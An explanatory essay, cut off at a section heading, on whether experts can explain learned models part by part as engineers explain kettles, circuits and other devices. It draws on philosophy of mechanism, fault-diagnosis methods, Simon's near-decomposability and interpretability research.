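# Can Experts Explain Learned Models Part by Part, as They Explain Engineered Devices?

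## What is a device, what is a learned model, and who counts as an expert?

Explaining a system part by part means naming its components, saying what each one does, and showing how they combine to produce a given behaviour. A mechanic can explain in this way why a car will not start. The starter motor turns only if the battery delivers enough current, and the engine fires only if fuel and a spark arrive together. The mechanic can find, check and replace the component responsible for each of these conditions.

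Nobody can explain in this way why a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, gives one answer and not another. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that when such a program summarises a financial document, no one can say at a precise level why it picks certain words over others, or why it makes mistakes on a task that it usually gets right. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) contrasted language models with cars, which engineers can design, assess and fix from the specifications of their components. People design only the procedure that trains a language model, and the resulting model does not divide easily into identifiable parts.

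A learned model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers set during training, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. The most capable learned models today are neural networks.

### Mechanism, decomposition and localisation

Philosophers of science have developed an account of part-by-part explanation, mostly from case studies in biology. Its central term is *mechanism*. Definitions multiplied in the decade after 1996, and many writers have since settled on the minimal version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015): a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions, suitably organised, are responsible for that phenomenon. Earlier definitions were stricter. Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking about mechanisms*, required the changes to be regular, and Bechtel and Abrahamsen,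 in *Explanation*, required the whole to perform a function. The minimal version drops both requirements, so it also covers processes that happen only once or serve no purpose.

The phenomenon to be explained in an electric kettle is that it heats water and switches itself off at the boil. An element heats the water. Steam from the boiling water travels down a channel to a small disc of two bonded metals. The metals expand by different amounts as they warm, so the disc snaps into a new shape and pushes open a switch. The parts are the element, channel, disc and switch, and what they do is heat, carry steam, snap and switch. Their organisation matters as much as the parts, because the disc has to sit where the steam arrives and the switch has to sit against the disc. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out, a sandpile has no organisation in this sense, since its mass is the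 sum of the masses of its grains however they are arranged.

Bechtel and Richardson's *Discovering Complexity* (1993), a book on how life scientists arrive at explanations, provides two more terms for the work of finding a mechanism. *Decomposition* means dividing a system or its behaviour into parts or sub-tasks that someone can study one at a time. The kettle's behaviour divides into heating the water, detecting the boil and cutting the power. *Localisation* means identifying which physical part carries out a given sub-task. The disc detects the boil, which someone can check by blocking the steam channel and seeing that the kettle keeps boiling.

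A kettle switches off when steam triggers its switch. A person who had never opened one might instead list these steps: measure the water's temperature, compare it with 100 °C, and switch off when the two match. No part of the kettle does any of this. With the lid open, much of the steam escapes, so the kettle may keep boiling. In a mountain town where water boils at 93 °C, the real kettle still switches off, while one that followed the imagined steps would boil dry.

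Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, made the same point about the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine's speed steady. As the engine speeds up, the governor's two spinning arms swing outward and, through a linkage, close the steam valve. The philosopher Timothy van Gelder had compared the governor with an imagined computer program that would do the same job in distinct steps, and had concluded that only the program divides into components with jobs of their own. Bechtel replied that the governor's parts do have separate jobs, though not the ones a person would list before examining it.

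Explanations of this kind also have to stop at some level of detail. The disc is itself a mechanism, and so is the metal it is made of. Glennan (2010), in *Mechanisms*, describes mechanisms as nested in this way, with what counts as a direct interaction depending on the level of analysis. A kettle repairer stops at "the disc snaps when it gets hot" and doesn't need metallurgy. For a neural network, choosing the level is most of the problem, and explaining why takes some arithmetic.

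### A neural network, from the arithmetic up

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in an image, or a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. A *neuron* is a unit inside the network that outputs one number, called its *activation*. To compute it, the neuron multiplies each number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to the total. One common rule replaces any negative total with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers. The activations of one layer are the inputs to the next, and the last layer gives the output. In a language model, the output is a score for each possible next word.

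Here is a network small enough to run by hand. It has two inputs and two neurons, A and B, and its output is the sum of the two neurons' activations. Neuron A has the weights 1 and −1, and neuron B has −1 and 1. Let the inputs be 12 and 15.

- Neuron A: (1 × 12) + (−1 × 15) = −3, which the rule turns into 0.
- Neuron B: (−1 × 12) + (1 × 15) = 3, which stays 3.
- Output: 0 + 3 = 3.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers don't know how to choose good weights for a real network in advance, so they start with random ones and let a training algorithm correct them. Suppose B's first weight were −0.90 and the correct output for this input were 3. B's total would be −10.8 + 15 = 4.2, which is too high. Changing the weight to −0.91 would lower the output to 4.08. The algorithm calculates a small correction like this for every weight at once, then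 moves on to more examples. A language model trains on one task, predicting the next word of a text, and repeats it trillions of times.

Large language models differ from simpler networks mostly in scale. Connecting every neuron in a layer of a thousand to every neuron in another layer of the same size takes a million weights, and large language models have billions of weights or even trillions. They also contain other operations, notably attention, which lets the computation at one word draw on earlier words, but all of it is arithmetic that a person could in principle check by hand.

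### What is known and what is missing

Anyone who holds a model's files can read every weight, record every activation on any input, and state the training procedure exactly. A Quanta Magazine article compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain with an electrode on each neuron. It adds that the numbers do not explain the model and are of little use for predicting how it will respond to a new prompt.

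The two-neuron network shows what is missing. It gives 3 again for inputs of 15 and 12, and 0 for 12 and 12, because it computes how far apart two numbers are, whichever is larger. The four weights don't include that description, but a reader can work it out from them in a minute. Suppose the inputs are a patient's systolic blood pressure in the left and right arms, in centimetres of mercury. A marked difference between the arms can point to a narrowed artery. A physician could now say that neuron A registers how far the pressure in the left arm exceeds that in the right. Further arithmetic could not have supplied this description, because it depends on knowing what the inputs measure.

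Nobody can understand a network with a few billion weights by looking at it for a minute. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, observe that one could in principle write out a language model in full as a single enormous mathematical function, but that this would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. All of the network's wiring can be seen, and any single cause can be tested by changing a weight and running the model again. The cause-and-effect structure is unknown in the sense that nobody has described it at a useful level, by grouping billions of tiny dependencies into a manageable number of parts and saying what each part is for.

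The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three ways of describing a mechanism: by the function it computes, by the step-by-step procedure it uses to do so, and by the physical machinery that carries out the procedure. Researchers studying a brain have to work on all three, but those studying a network start with the complete machinery, or at least its exact mathematical equivalent, and have to recover the procedure from it.

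Experts can explain very small pieces of a learned model's behaviour part by part. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a language model whose trainers forced most of its weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few dozen connections instead of the thousands in an ordinary network. One of its tasks was to close quoted text in computer code with the same mark that had opened it. Near the start of the computation, one neuron signals that there is a quotation mark and another signals whether it is single or double. A later step copies the type to the end of the text. This is like explaining a kettle by its parts, but the model is much smaller than the leading ones, and large parts of its computation remain unexplained.

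Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the neurons, weights and other obvious structural units of ordinary networks often don't match any meaningful role. A leading hypothesis, superposition, holds that networks store more properties of their input than they have neurons. Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has one true division into parts, and would judge each proposed division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. By that test, a kettle can be divided by function or by material, but a division that assigns boil detection to the power cord fails. It would wrongly imply that the kettle still switches off at the boil when its steam channel is blocked.

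### Grown systems

People who train networks often compare the work to gardening. Amodei credits his colleague Chris Olah with the remark that these systems are "grown more than they are built". In Amodei's comparison, a gardener chooses the species and provides water, sunlight and a trellis, which roughly determine where the plant will grow, but its exact shape is unpredictable. A developer chooses the network's general architecture, the kind of data and the training algorithm, and the model's inner workings emerge from these. Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard University, made a similar comparison to Quanta Magazine. Someone who grows a tomato from seed has done the watering and weeding, he said, "but how on earth does that tomato plant work?"

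The comparison describes the origin of these systems well, but a system that was grown rather than designed can still be explained by its parts. Nobody designed the heart, and Bechtel and Abrahamsen use it as their model case of a mechanism: four chambers contract and relax, four valves stop blood from flowing backwards, and the timing of these operations makes a pump. A grown system lacks a designer's drawings, but Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, sees no reason in principle why methods that worked in biology should fail on neural networks. He cites other philosophers who would study large AI systems as one studies organisms, by their functional organisation. Networks are in some ways easier to study, since an experimenter can alter one number and leave everything else exactly as it was. But success with hearts does not settle whether networks have parts as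 separate as valves and chambers.

### Two kinds of expert

Whoever designs a kettle has to understand both boiling and switches, but no one person needs both kinds of knowledge to train a model. A team that can't read X-rays can train a model on ones that radiologists have labelled, and the radiologists don't need to know what a model's weights are. "Expert" can therefore mean someone who knows the subject the model is trained on or someone who knows how models are trained.

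The *domain expert*, such as a radiologist, a chess grandmaster or a biologist, is a specialist in the subject the model works on. This person knows which distinctions matter, which errors are dangerous, and when a right answer rests on a bad reason, but usually cannot find out what a given set of activations does. The *interpretability researcher* is a specialist in how trained networks compute. This person can switch off a component and measure the effect, but may not recognise what the component detects. With the two-neuron network, the researcher can find that it computes a difference, but the physician is needed to recognise that difference as a clinical sign.

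Experts in networks and experts in a model's subject matter can't simply hand results to each other. Rabiza notes that even a plain-language description of a network's component makes sense only to a reader with the right background, and that some of what networks respond to is too abstract for people to grasp at all. In biology, Amodei writes, models have become better at predicting DNA and protein sequence data, but the patterns behind the predictions often give biologists no insight. Writers on the subject also tend to sort audiences into theorists and non-specialists, which leaves no clear place for a radiologist, who is an expert on lungs but not on networks.

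Domain experts also bring a task list, and Bechtel's warning about such lists applies. A human driver might say that steering means watching the edges of the road, but an early self-driving system built by the roboticist Dean Pomerleau used the grass at the roadside to judge the road's direction. Scientific American recounts that the system failed when a bridge appeared, and that only extensive testing of its responses to different images revealed its reliance on grass as the cause.

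### Three tests of an explanation

An engineer's explanation earns its keep in three ways, and the same tests can apply to explanations of learned models.

An explanation of how a device works lets people predict what it will do in conditions they have not tried. Someone who knows how a kettle detects the boil can say what will happen with the lid open. Pomerleau did not know enough about how the network worked to make such a prediction before it reached the bridge. But prediction alone is weak evidence that someone has an explanation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it.

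Explaining a device part by part guides repair. If a kettle doesn't switch off because limescale has blocked its steam channel, clearing the channel fixes it. By contrast, a barometer's needle helps predict rain, but holding the needle up doesn't prevent rain. According to Millière and Buckner, one distinctive merit of explanation by mechanism is that it shows where one can intervene to change a phenomenon, which a bare description of regularities does not.

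It supports a safety claim, which is a claim about what the system will not do under any condition of normal use. Many kettles have a second cut-out, placed against the heating element, that breaks the circuit when the element overheats. From this part, the maker can argue that a kettle switched on empty will shut itself off even though no steam reaches the disc, without testing every way a person might leave a kettle on. The general reason, according to Glennan, is that knowing a mechanism's parts and their organisation lets one work out when a dependency will hold, which is roughly whenever the mechanism does not break down. Amodei reports that developers of high-stakes financial and safety-critical applications often do without AI models because nobody can fully set the limits of the models' behaviour, and a few mistakes could do great harm. In mortgage lending, the obstacle can be the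 law, which requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions.

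## How do engineers explain and repair a device?

Engineers generally explain a device by stating what it is for, dividing that job into smaller jobs, and finding the part that does each one. They then apply the known law of each part, combine the results to predict the device's behaviour, and compare the prediction with what it actually does. If a kettle takes five minutes to boil a litre of water when it should take under three, a repairer can usually find the cause by following the same steps, with one instrument and some arithmetic.

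### From the function to the parts and back

Engineers have to start with a device's function because they cannot derive it from physics alone. Kroes (1998), in *Technological Explanations*, describes a technological object such as a screwdriver as having a dual nature. It is a physical object, and it also has a function, but only because people use it as a means to an end. A slow kettle, for example, obeys the laws of physics and is too slow only for someone who wants tea sooner.

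The job of boiling water divides into three tasks. The mains lead delivers electrical power, the element turns it into heat, and the element's surface passes the heat to the water. If the element has a resistance of 24 ohms and the supply is 230 volts, the laws of electricity give a power of 230² ÷ 24, or about 2,200 watts. Warming a litre of water by one degree takes about 4,190 joules, so warming it from 20 °C to 100 °C takes about 335,000 joules. Dividing the energy by the power gives 152 seconds, plus a little more time because some heat escapes.

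Five minutes is about twice the predicted time, so the water is receiving about half the expected power. Some elements consist of two 48-ohm wires in parallel, with a combined resistance of 24 ohms. If one wire breaks, the resistance rises to 48 ohms, the power falls to 1,100 watts, and the time rises to just over five minutes. A drop in the supply to 163 volts would have the same effect, but an engineer can distinguish the two faults by measuring the element's resistance. If it is 48 ohms, replacing the element will fix the kettle.

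### Laws that hold in any device

The calculation works because a heating wire obeys the same law in a kettle, in a toaster and on a bench. Johan de Kleer and John Seely Brown, researchers at Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto, turned this into a rule while developing a way for programs to reason about machines, which they call a qualitative physics (Brown and de Kleer, 1984, *A Framework For A Qualitative Physics*). The rule, "no function in structure", is that the law an engineer writes for a part may not assume that the rest of the device works as intended.

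The rule is easy to break, as a wall switch shows. "When the switch is on, the light is on" is true in most living rooms, but it assumes a live supply, a working bulb and no second switch on the same line. A law that follows the rule describes only the switch: when it is closed, its two terminals are at the same voltage, and when it is open, no current passes between them. This remains true if the switch is moved to a doorbell or disconnected.

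"The disc detects the boil" describes the function of a kettle's disc, and it can be false when the lid is open. The disc's law, "the disc snaps when it gets hot enough", remains true even then.

Murdock (1997), summarizing de Kleer's *How Circuits Work* (1984), describes a program called EQUAL that starts from a qualitative description of a circuit's structure and works out what the circuit could do. The program would prove little if its author had written the purpose of the whole circuit into the laws of the parts, since it would then return only what the author had put in. Keeping that purpose out of the laws matters even more in repair. When one part breaks, the rest of the device no longer works as intended, so any law that depends on it doing so fails just when the repairer needs it.

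### A diagnosis worked in full

The slow kettle had one bad part, and arithmetic was almost enough to find it. Often, though, several different faults would produce the same symptoms. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) describes a program that handles this case, the General Diagnostic Engine, and demonstrates it on a circuit of five parts.

The circuit has five inputs, A to E, set to 3, 2, 2, 3 and 3. Three multipliers feed two adders:

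- Multiplier M1 computes X = A × C = 3 × 2 = 6.
- Multiplier M2 computes Y = B × D = 2 × 3 = 6.
- Multiplier M3 computes Z = C × E = 2 × 3 = 6.
- Adder A1 computes the output F = X + Y = 12.
- Adder A2 computes the output G = Y + Z = 12.

Someone measures the outputs. G is 12, as it should be, but F is 10.

The prediction that F would be 12 assumed that M1, M2 and A1 were all working. Since F is 10, at least one of them is faulty. De Kleer and Williams use the term *conflict* for a set of parts that cannot all be working.

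Another conflict comes from the output that looks right, G. If M1 is healthy, X is 6. If A1 is healthy too, Y must be 4, because F is 10. If M3 is healthy, Z is 6, and a healthy A2 would add 4 and 6 to give G = 10. But G is 12, so A1, A2, M1 and M3 cannot all be healthy. M2 is not part of this conflict, because the engineer found Y by working backwards from F, without using M2's law. An engineer can reason backwards through an adder even though its signal flows only forwards.

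A diagnosis is a set of faulty parts that accounts for everything observed, so it must include at least one part from each conflict. A1 and M1 each belong to both conflicts, and either is a sufficient diagnosis by itself. M2 belongs only to the conflict from F. It cannot be the only faulty part, since a wrong Y would have made both outputs wrong, but it could be faulty together with M3 or A2 if the other part's error canceled its own at G. That leaves four *minimal* diagnoses, from which no part can be dropped. Of the 32 possible combinations of healthy and faulty parts, 27 fit the readings, and in each of these, all the parts of at least one minimal diagnosis are faulty.

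Each minimal diagnosis predicts values for the three points inside the circuit that nobody has yet measured:

| Faulty parts | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| M1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| M2 and M3 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| M2 and A2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

If each part independently has a one per cent chance of failing, the probability that only A1 has failed is about 48 per cent, and the same is true of M1. Each two-part diagnosis is about a hundred times less likely. X is the best place to measure next because, as the table shows, it is the only point where the two leading diagnoses imply different values.

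The program reaches the same answer by calculation. It measures uncertainty as entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where the *p*s are the probabilities of the remaining diagnoses, and chooses the measurement expected to leave the least uncertainty. de Kleer and Williams show that it can do this without working through every outcome. If one ignores diagnoses that predict no value for a point, the score for measuring there is 1 + Σ *p* ln *p*, where the *p*s are now the probabilities of the possible readings. Lower scores are better, and a score of 1 means that the measurement is expected to provide no information. At X the readings 4 and 6 are about equally likely, so the score is 1 + 2 × (0.5 × ln 0.5), or 0.31. At Z a reading of 6 is almost certain, so the score is close to 1. When the rarer faults are included, the program calculates scores of 0.28 for X, 0.94 for Y and 0.97 for Z.

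The method also reproduces repairers' habit of testing a long chain in the middle. When four identical parts in a row give a wrong final output, the best place to measure is halfway along. If the first part is two and a half times as likely to fail as each of the others, the best place is just after it.

In the example, X turns out to be 6. A fault in M1 alone can no longer explain the readings, and the probability that A1 alone is faulty rises to 94 per cent. de Kleer and Williams suggest that a repairer can stop at around 90 per cent, or later if a mistake would be expensive. Stopping here would have been a mistake, because they had set up the unlikely case in which M2's result is 2 too low and A2's is 2 too high, so that the errors cancel at G. A repairer who fitted a new A1 would still have read 10 at F. Measuring Y gives 4, which proves M2 faulty, and measuring Z gives 6, which brings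 the probability that M2 and A2 are the faulty pair to 97 per cent.

This procedure requires only the circuit diagram and a description of how each part behaves when it works. It doesn't need a list of the ways parts can break. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, Reiter posed the same general problem for any system with a description. The task is to find the components whose malfunction would explain the difference between what the system does and what it should do.

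But the procedure needs a correct diagram. De Kleer and Williams also assume that parts fail independently and that no part's behaviour changes over time. The second assumption excludes intermittent loose connections and any component with a memory. The number of possible combinations of faults also doubles with every part added. The work stays manageable because one, two or three faults usually explain the symptoms, and because designers deliberately limit how much components interact, a property called near-decomposability. For very large devices, de Kleer and Williams recommend treating whole modules as single parts and opening a module only when the evidence suggests that it contains a fault.

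### What technicians and other experts do

Human repairers don't calculate entropies, and many reason about the device less than the textbook method suggests. Rasmussen (1969), in *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record*, recorded electronics technicians at a Danish research establishment thinking aloud as they looked for faults in oscilloscopes, television receivers and multichannel analysers. The technicians were known as efficient troubleshooters and knew the instruments as users, but they didn't specialise in repairing them.

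In thirty preliminary cases, the technicians usually used the picture on the instrument's screen to choose which subsystem to examine, and then ignored it. Within the subsystem they followed a routine. They might first replace the vacuum tubes, a common cause of failure, and then check voltages and waveforms one by one against normal values. They seldom reasoned from how the circuit worked. Rasmussen included faults that anyone could have identified by thinking about the screen display for a while. The technicians sometimes mentioned the revealing feature of the display aloud, but still found the fault by following the routine.

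Rasmussen concluded that the technicians' procedure kept each decision simple and identified most faults very efficiently. The program by de Kleer and Williams minimises the number of measurements and assumes that every measurement takes the same effort. But a technician with a probe in hand can take another voltage reading in seconds with little thought, whereas a clever inference takes effort and may be wrong. The technicians checked their readings against normal values that a designer had already worked out or a predecessor had learned from working instruments. An expert can repair a device without explaining it as long as someone has supplied a reliable account of normal behaviour at every stage.

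Experts and beginners explain systems differently. Hmelo-Silver and Pfeffer (2004) asked middle-school children, trainee teachers and aquarium experts how an aquarium works, and sorted what they said and drew into structures, behaviours and functions. In a filter, for example, the sponge is a structure, trapping waste is a behaviour, and keeping the water fit for fish is a function. Novices concentrated on the static parts they could see, while experts connected all three levels. In an account of later work published by SERC (2010), a science education centre at Carleton College, Hmelo-Silver reports the same pattern for human biology. Novices mostly named structures, sometimes gave functions, and rarely described behaviour.

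Engineers use laws to explain behaviour, which links a device's structure to its function. Someone who knows only that the heating element boils the water can name a structure and its function, but cannot predict how long boiling will take. An aquarium is only partly designed, so these interviews are better evidence about how people describe systems than about how they repair them.

People are also poor judges of whether they have this link. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a study in which Rozenblit and Keil asked participants to rate how well they understood how 48 things, such as zips and can openers, work. The participants then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. People overestimated their understanding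 of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later studies found that experts also overestimate their understanding of mechanisms.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers a likely reason: people mistake knowing how to operate a thing for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works often only wants to know how to connect a phone to it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that easy access to search engines and AI answers may make the illusion worse, because people may mistake what they could look up for what they understand. An expert's feeling of having understood a device is therefore weak evidence of understanding, and a prediction written down before the measurement is much better.

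### Working without a blueprint

Unlike the repairers described so far, hardware reverse engineers often start without a diagram. They recover a finished chip's netlist, which lists its logic elements and the connections between them, and try to work out what the circuit does. In *SoK*, a review of two decades of this research, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) give security as a main reason for doing it, since it lets people verify a design, check a supply chain and look for vulnerabilities.

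In *An Exploratory Study of Hardware Reverse Engineering Technical and Cognitive Processes*, Becker, Wiesen and colleagues (2020) watched people make sense of a netlist, the part of hardware reverse engineering that no fully automatic tool could do. They trained computer security students for 14 weeks, selected eight who had scored above 95 per cent on the practice tasks, and recruited one professional with five years of experience. Each person received a netlist of 4,653 components with no names, modules or hierarchy. Their task was to remove its watermark, a hidden pattern that lets a designer prove that someone has copied a circuit.

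All eight students succeeded, in 254 minutes on average. The fastest took 169 minutes and the slowest 398, while the professional took 162. Everyone went through the same three phases: searching for components that might belong to the watermark, checking which ones did, and altering those. The students spent 12 per cent of their time searching, 58 per cent checking and 30 per cent altering. They alternated between writing scripts to scan the whole netlist and inspecting individual components on screen, 123 of them on average.

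The fastest student was not the best programmer. Only 47 per cent of the fastest student's scripts were free of syntax errors, against 73 per cent of the slowest student's, but the fastest student ran fewer than half as many scripts. The fastest student divided the problem into smaller ones and was already planning how to remove the watermark while still checking candidates. One difficulty in extracting data delayed the fastest student by ten minutes and the slowest by 72. The fastest student also scored highest on a test of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, but with so few participants this is only a hint that working memory helps. *REVERSIM* (2023), which describes a software environment for such experiments, notes a proposal to exploit mental limits by designing protected circuits that overload an analyst.

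The participants explained very little of the chip. Only 54 of its 4,653 components had anything to do with the watermark, and they could ignore the rest. They had no blueprint, but the netlist contained no errors, each component computed a known logical function, and Becker and colleagues had supplied the original paper describing how the watermark worked. The participants therefore knew roughly what they were looking for, and had to work out how a human designer had grouped the components.

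### When a machine can check the answer

People do similar work on software. Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the processor, usually discarding the comments and most of the names. Recovering readable source code from the finished program is called decompiling. Decompiling a single video game used to take teams of volunteers years, but by October 2026 hobbyists were doing it with AI. 404 Media reported in "Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down..." (October 2026) that decomp.dev, a site for such projects, had announced its closure on 15 October, saying that AI had broken the community side of the work.

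"Decompilation on Steroids" (TechSpot, October 2026) explains that games suit AI agents well because software can check the agent's work against the original game. In the strictest form of the check, the agent writes source code for one small piece of the game, compiles it with the same compiler the studio used, and compares the output with the original instruction by instruction. Any difference shows where the code is wrong. The agent can try thousands of times without a person judging the attempts, and a piece that matches needs no further work.

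A perfect match proves that the new source code does the same thing as the old, but not that anyone understands it. Code that works out how far a character falls would match just as well if the agent had named it "function 212" and given its variables single letters. Choosing the right names requires knowing what the code is for, which the check doesn't test.

The check also relies on somebody having written the game in readable source code, divided the code into pieces and run it through a compiler that still exists. There is therefore source code to recover and a way to know when it has been recovered. A trained network has no such source code, and an agent that reproduced its weights exactly would have a copy of the network but no explanation of its parts.

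### Where engineers lack a mechanism, or have too many

Engineers also build reliable things that they cannot explain in the way they explain a kettle. Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer turned historian, gives an example in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). Between 1916 and 1926, William Durand and Everett Lesley tested model aircraft propellers in a wind tunnel at Stanford University because no theory of the time could predict a propeller's performance accurately enough for design. They systematically varied the shape and running conditions, measured the results and published them for designers to use.

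Vincenti argues that such data let engineers design without a complete theory. A designer could choose a good propeller from the measurements without knowing how the air moved around each section of the blade. But the data are reliable only near the conditions tested, whereas the kettle calculation works for any voltage the element can withstand. Much of engineering mixes the two kinds of knowledge, using a known law for one part and a fitted curve for another.

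In large plants, engineers may understand every part and still fail to foresee what the parts will do together. Rasmussen reviewed 29 serious accidents at nuclear installations, reported in the journal *Nuclear Safety* between 1959 and 1965. Most began during unusual operations such as start-up, experiments or maintenance. People's actions set off about three quarters of the accidents, but a simple slip was essential in only three accidents, presumably because designers had foreseen simple slips and guarded against them. Rasmussen judged that in nearly all the cases the operators could have acted correctly if they had known what state the plant was in. They also tended to distrust instruments that indicated something rare and dangerous. Rasmussen concluded that a designer cannot foresee and analyse all the conditions in which a plant will have to operate.

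The sociologist Charles Perrow made this the centre of *Normal Accidents* (1984), which opens with the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Water leaked into an air system that worked the plant's instruments, and the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve on the reactor then opened, as it should have, but stuck open. A light in the control room indicated that the valve had closed, because the light registered the signal to close and not the valve's position. The operators, misled about how much water the reactor held, reduced its emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

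An engineer could have explained any one of these ordinary faults in a sentence. Perrow argued that when a system has many hidden interactions, and trouble spreads through it faster than people can work out what is happening, some such accidents are bound to occur however carefully its designers treat the individual parts. De Kleer and Williams's method would also have had difficulty, because it relies on a correct diagram to find faulty parts, and no diagram of the pumps would have shown water in the instrument air.

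## What must be true of a system before it can be explained part by part?

Experts can explain a system part by part only if its parts affect one another weakly enough and the experts know how they do so. The operators at Three Mile Island did not know about one connection between parts, the leak that let water into the instrument air. Herbert Simon, an economist and computer scientist, stated the first condition precisely in 1962.

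### Strong ties inside, weak ties between

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) imagines a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, temperatures even out within each room in hours and between rooms over days.

A building with two rooms of two cubicles each is small enough that we can calculate how heat flows through it. Each number below is a coupling, the rate in degrees per hour at which one cubicle warms for each degree that another is hotter.

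| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A2 | 1 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 1 |
| B2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

Suppose room A's cubicles start at 30 and 20 °C, and room B's at 10 and 0 °C. Ignoring room B gives a prediction of 25.7 and 24.3 °C in room A after an hour. The full calculation gives 25.3 and 23.9 °C, so ignoring room B causes an error of 0.4 °C. A temperature difference within a room halves every 21 minutes, while the difference between the two rooms' averages takes 17 hours to halve. After the first few hours, each room's cubicles are at nearly the same temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough to track them.

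Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over short periods, and over long periods it depends on them only through an aggregate, here the average temperature.

If every coupling is set to 1, as if the wall between the rooms were another thin partition, room A's cubicles are at 15.3 and 15.1 °C after an hour, and the person who ignored room B is wrong by nine or ten degrees. Every temperature difference halves in about ten minutes, so room A never has time to settle by itself, and nobody can study it separately.

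The second building still has a short description because all its couplings are equal. Each cubicle drifts towards the average of the whole building, and that average stands in for all the other cubicles. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) describes a larger example, a simulated linear network of 5,000 neurons whose connections confine its activity to six dimensions, so six numbers specify the state of all 5,000. Strong coupling everywhere prevents a division into rooms, but it prevents explanation only if the couplings also lack a pattern that allows a short description.

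Grouping parts wrongly can make a separable system look inseparable. Someone who grouped A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 would find couplings of 0.01 inside each group and 1 between the groups, and might conclude that the building has no separable parts. There are three ways to split four cubicles into pairs, and only one matches the rooms. There are about 5 × 10²⁸ ways to split a hundred parts into two equal groups.

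Simon illustrates the value of separability with a safe that has ten dials of a hundred settings each. A thief trying combinations blindly needs fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can solve the dials one at a time in about 500 attempts.

Simon thought that many natural systems, from molecules to firms with departments, are nearly decomposable, even though very few of the systems one could write down are. He reasoned that complex things form much faster when they can build on stable intermediate pieces. This reasoning may not apply to a neural network, since training adjusts all the weights together. Simon also admitted that the world may look hierarchical partly because people fail to notice or understand the things that are not.

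### Removing one part at a time

Bechtel and Richardson treat near-decomposability as an assumption that scientists start from and that may prove false. In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner showed that juice pressed from yeast could ferment sugar without living cells, and he credited a single agent, which he called zymase. Later chemists corrected this explanation by dividing the process further, into a chain of about a dozen reactions involving many enzymes. Further division does not help when each part's contribution depends mainly on the rest of the system. Bechtel and Richardson discuss neural networks as a possible example, because a network's behaviour may come from the pattern of connections without any unit having a sub-task that a person could name.

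An investigator who studies a system only by removing parts can be misled, even when the parts are well separated. If a cellar has two pumps and either can keep it dry, removing one at a time leaves the cellar dry, and the investigator might wrongly conclude that neither pump matters.

| Pump 1 | Pump 2 | Cellar |
|---|---|---|
| in place | in place | dry |
| removed | in place | dry |
| in place | removed | dry |
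| removed | removed | flooded |

Someone who removes each pump in turn, and puts it back before removing the other, never sees the last row, where both are missing, and concludes that neither pump matters. Watching the cellar on an ordinary day may not help, because the second pump may start only when the water rises. Language models can also compensate when a researcher switches off a component. Removing parts in pairs would show that each pump backs up the other, but a device with 3,510 parts has about 6.2 million pairs, and some functions have more than one backup, which testing pairs would miss.

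The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If both pumps share a fuse, removing it floods the cellar, and someone could wrongly conclude that the fuse pumps water. A plumber with a plan of the pipes and wiring would avoid both mistakes.

*Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002) makes fun of biologists, the author's own profession, for relying on such experiments. It imagines them trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components. They buy a large supply of identical radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One researcher finds that the music depends on a long metal rod, and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds a radio that plays without the rod but needs a graphite object, which is named the Really Important Component. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two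 the radio needs. An engineer would probably have recognised the rod and the graphite object as aerials for different wavebands.

Lazebnik grants that this research would sometimes fix a radio, for instance when one component is visibly burnt. It would fail when several adjustable components were slightly out of tune, since neither their appearance nor their connections would show it. Lazebnik thinks engineers succeed because they share a standard, quantitative language. A circuit diagram gives the value of each component, and anyone with the training can recognize a familiar group of components, such as an amplifier, in a device they have never seen. This requires having the diagram, and Lazebnik had lost the one for the real radio, which was still broken.

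### A chip that students understand

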